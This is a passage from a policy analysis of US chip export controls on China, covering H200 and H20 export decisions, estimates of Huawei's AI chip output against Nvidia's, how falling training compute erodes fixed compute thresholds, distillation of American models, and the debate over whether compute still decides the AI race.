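The United States has also tried selling chips to China. On 8 December 2025 it decided to allow exports of Nvidia's H200, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming denial.

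Feith told the Senate that China had received no H200s by April. He thought Chinese resistance might be as much a reason as the fairly restrictive conditions the Commerce Department had attached to the licences. Some officials in Beijing may want to make Chinese developers use Huawei's chips. Others may be waiting for an offer of Blackwell chips, or may see no need for the H200 while companies can smuggle or rent better chips.

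China imported almost $18 billion worth of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. When Washington lifted the restriction in July, the Chinese government limited imports itself, according to Epoch AI.

These episodes are a problem for any plan that offers China chips as a reward. Such plans include the MIRI draft, with its presumption of approval for members, and Belfield's agreement, if it ever admitted China. A larger offer might succeed if Beijing is holding out for better chips, but if it mainly wants to build up Huawei, it may turn down even good chips that come with inspectors. The United Arab Emirates has no comparable chip industry to protect and accepted close monitoring of its data centres. Conditional access therefore looks much more promising for importers like the Emirates than for China.

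### Chinese chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is far from replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated the two companies' 2026 output from the supply of memory, reported production plans and the published performance of their chips:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their total computing power, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
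| Peak speed of a leading chip, in 4-bit operations a second | 2 × 10^15 (Ascend 950) | 13.5 × 10^15 (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip, in terabytes a second | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |

Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent on the estimate most favourable to Huawei. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips. Huawei does best on memory bandwidth per dollar, where it may equal Nvidia. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model generates answers, so Huawei's chips compete better at this than at training.

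Other American estimates are similar. IFP put Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2 per cent of American production. Even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated their computing power at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in the first year and 2 per cent in the second. Chinese companies have made bolder claims. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Training one large model this way, though an achievement, wouldn't show that China could make enough chips for all its developers.

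Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2026. If it then has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese factories also lack the most advanced lithography machines, so Huawei's chips will probably trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The controls on memory and chipmaking machines therefore hold Huawei back most, and South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan matter as much to those controls as the United States does. These allies could weaken the controls by selling more to China, and Feith complains that Dutch and Japanese suppliers still sell it large amounts of chipmaking equipment.

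Huawei makes only a small share of the world's AI chips, but that is clearly enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. A tenth of its 2026 production, or 88,000 H100-equivalents, could complete one in about six weeks at 30 per cent of top speed. The real time would be longer, since Huawei designed half of these chips for running finished models. Amodei's coalition and the other clubs that leave China out can therefore keep China behind, but they cannot ensure that no dangerous model is trained there.

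Chinese chip production is less of a threat to a club's leverage over other countries. O'Keefe feared that states expelled from his club would turn to Chinese suppliers. Huawei can hardly supply many of them while Chinese developers are short of chips, and Epoch AI's forecast suggests the shortage will last for most of the decade.

### Models that need less compute

Compute thresholds face a different difficulty, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models his company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. President Biden's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have missed them. Kaplan added that public estimates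 of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

A short calculation shows how quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning. Suppose that training a model of a given ability takes *T* operations today and that this amount falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it takes:

*T* ÷ *r*^*t*

The table starts from 10^26 and uses the slow estimate of a threefold fall, from the source Scher and colleagues cite, and the fast estimate of a tenfold fall, from IFP. It also gives the number of H100s that could complete the run in 90 days at 30 per cent of top speed.

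| Years later | Compute needed, threefold fall | H100s | Compute needed, tenfold fall | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 43,000 | 10^26 | 43,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 14,000 | 10^25 | 4,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 10^24 | 430 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,600 | 10^23 | 43 |

At the faster rate, a training run that at first needs a huge data centre would need only a few racks three years later. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the threshold each year to keep up, but a regulator would then have to supervise many more developers and much smaller clusters. Neither rate is certain to continue.

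Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a model to answer questions, not of training one, so the estimate should not go into this table. Results on individual tests can differ greatly from the average. For example, answering a question on a PhD-level science test at 75 per cent accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year.

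Cheaper answers let a country do more with the chips it has, though they do not affect how much compute a training run takes. If the whole 13-fold fall came from more efficient models, work that now needs 10,000 chips would need about 770 after a year and 59 after two. The true effect is smaller, because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware. Even so, limits on the size of data centres, such as the 1,000-chip licensing threshold in Trager and colleagues' scheme, would allow more AI use each year. Belfield's main penalty, refusing to sell a state more chips, would also hurt a state less if it only wanted to keep using models of the same quality.

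A country that wants to stay at the frontier is in a much weaker position. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the share of the world's AI computing power held by a country that buys no more AI chips will fall by about 60 per cent each year.

Leading developers also use far more compute than goes into their largest training runs. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million H100-hours at 30 per cent of top speed, which would cost about $190 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026. Most of that must have gone on experiments, other training runs and serving customers. This fits Kaplan's view that compute is still "perhaps the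 most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have contributed more to recent progress.

Limits on a company's total computing supply therefore remain more effective than limits on single training runs. The AI Futures Project's fixed shares, for example, would still constrain a developer whose best model took only 10^25 FLOP to train. Chip export controls have the same advantage, since a country with few chips can run few experiments.

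### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from leading American models, partly to offset the chip controls (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

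Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regarded it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The documents show that developers use the technique, but not how good their models would be without it. Each side also has a reason to favour its own account, since Washington can present China's success as theft and Chinese companies would rather credit their engineers.

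A developer that distills another company's model still needs chips to train and run its own. But distillation particularly weakens Amodei's strategy of denying China chips, because an American company that sells access to its best model may be giving away some of what the controls protect. O'Keefe's controls on model weights would not help, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. American companies could block suspicious accounts, but they would have to share information about customers, much as Egan and Heim proposed for cloud companies. Distillation helps the AI Futures Project's plan to start pacing at home, because that plan counts on China's dependence on American models.

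### Does compute still decide the race?

Chatham House argues that chips are an outdated chokepoint. It says that smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce, better algorithms reduce the need for the best chips, and countries benefit from AI by using it widely, for which smaller models are often enough. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals.

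Feith thinks compute will probably be the deciding factor, because China already has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend. He points out that leaders at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent have named the shortage of advanced chips as the main limit on their ambitions. DeepSeek can serve as evidence for both sides, because it found ways to do more with less compute, but American companies can use the same methods on many more chips.

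Feith has the stronger evidence on which country will lead. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, counting Chinese-made chips. But a lead is not enough for a safety regime if the country behind can still build a dangerous model, and the evidence on that point supports Chatham House.

Feith denies that the controls are what drives China to make its own chips, noting that it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American restrictions. But experts cited in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) said that the latest restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term while giving Beijing more reason to develop its own. If they are right, each tightening increases American bargaining power now but reduces it later,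 so a government that wants to trade chips for inspections should not wait long.

Chatham House would add further controls, such as compute thresholds, limits on who may use powerful models and how, and checks on cloud customers. The thresholds would erode for the same reason it gives for doubting chip controls. It also warns that American policy is inconsistent, and that objection is harder to answer. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, allowed it in July, approved the H200 in December and cut off much of China's rented computing in November 2026. A government asked to admit inspectors permanently in return for chips would have to consider whether Washington might stop supplying the chips while the inspections continued.
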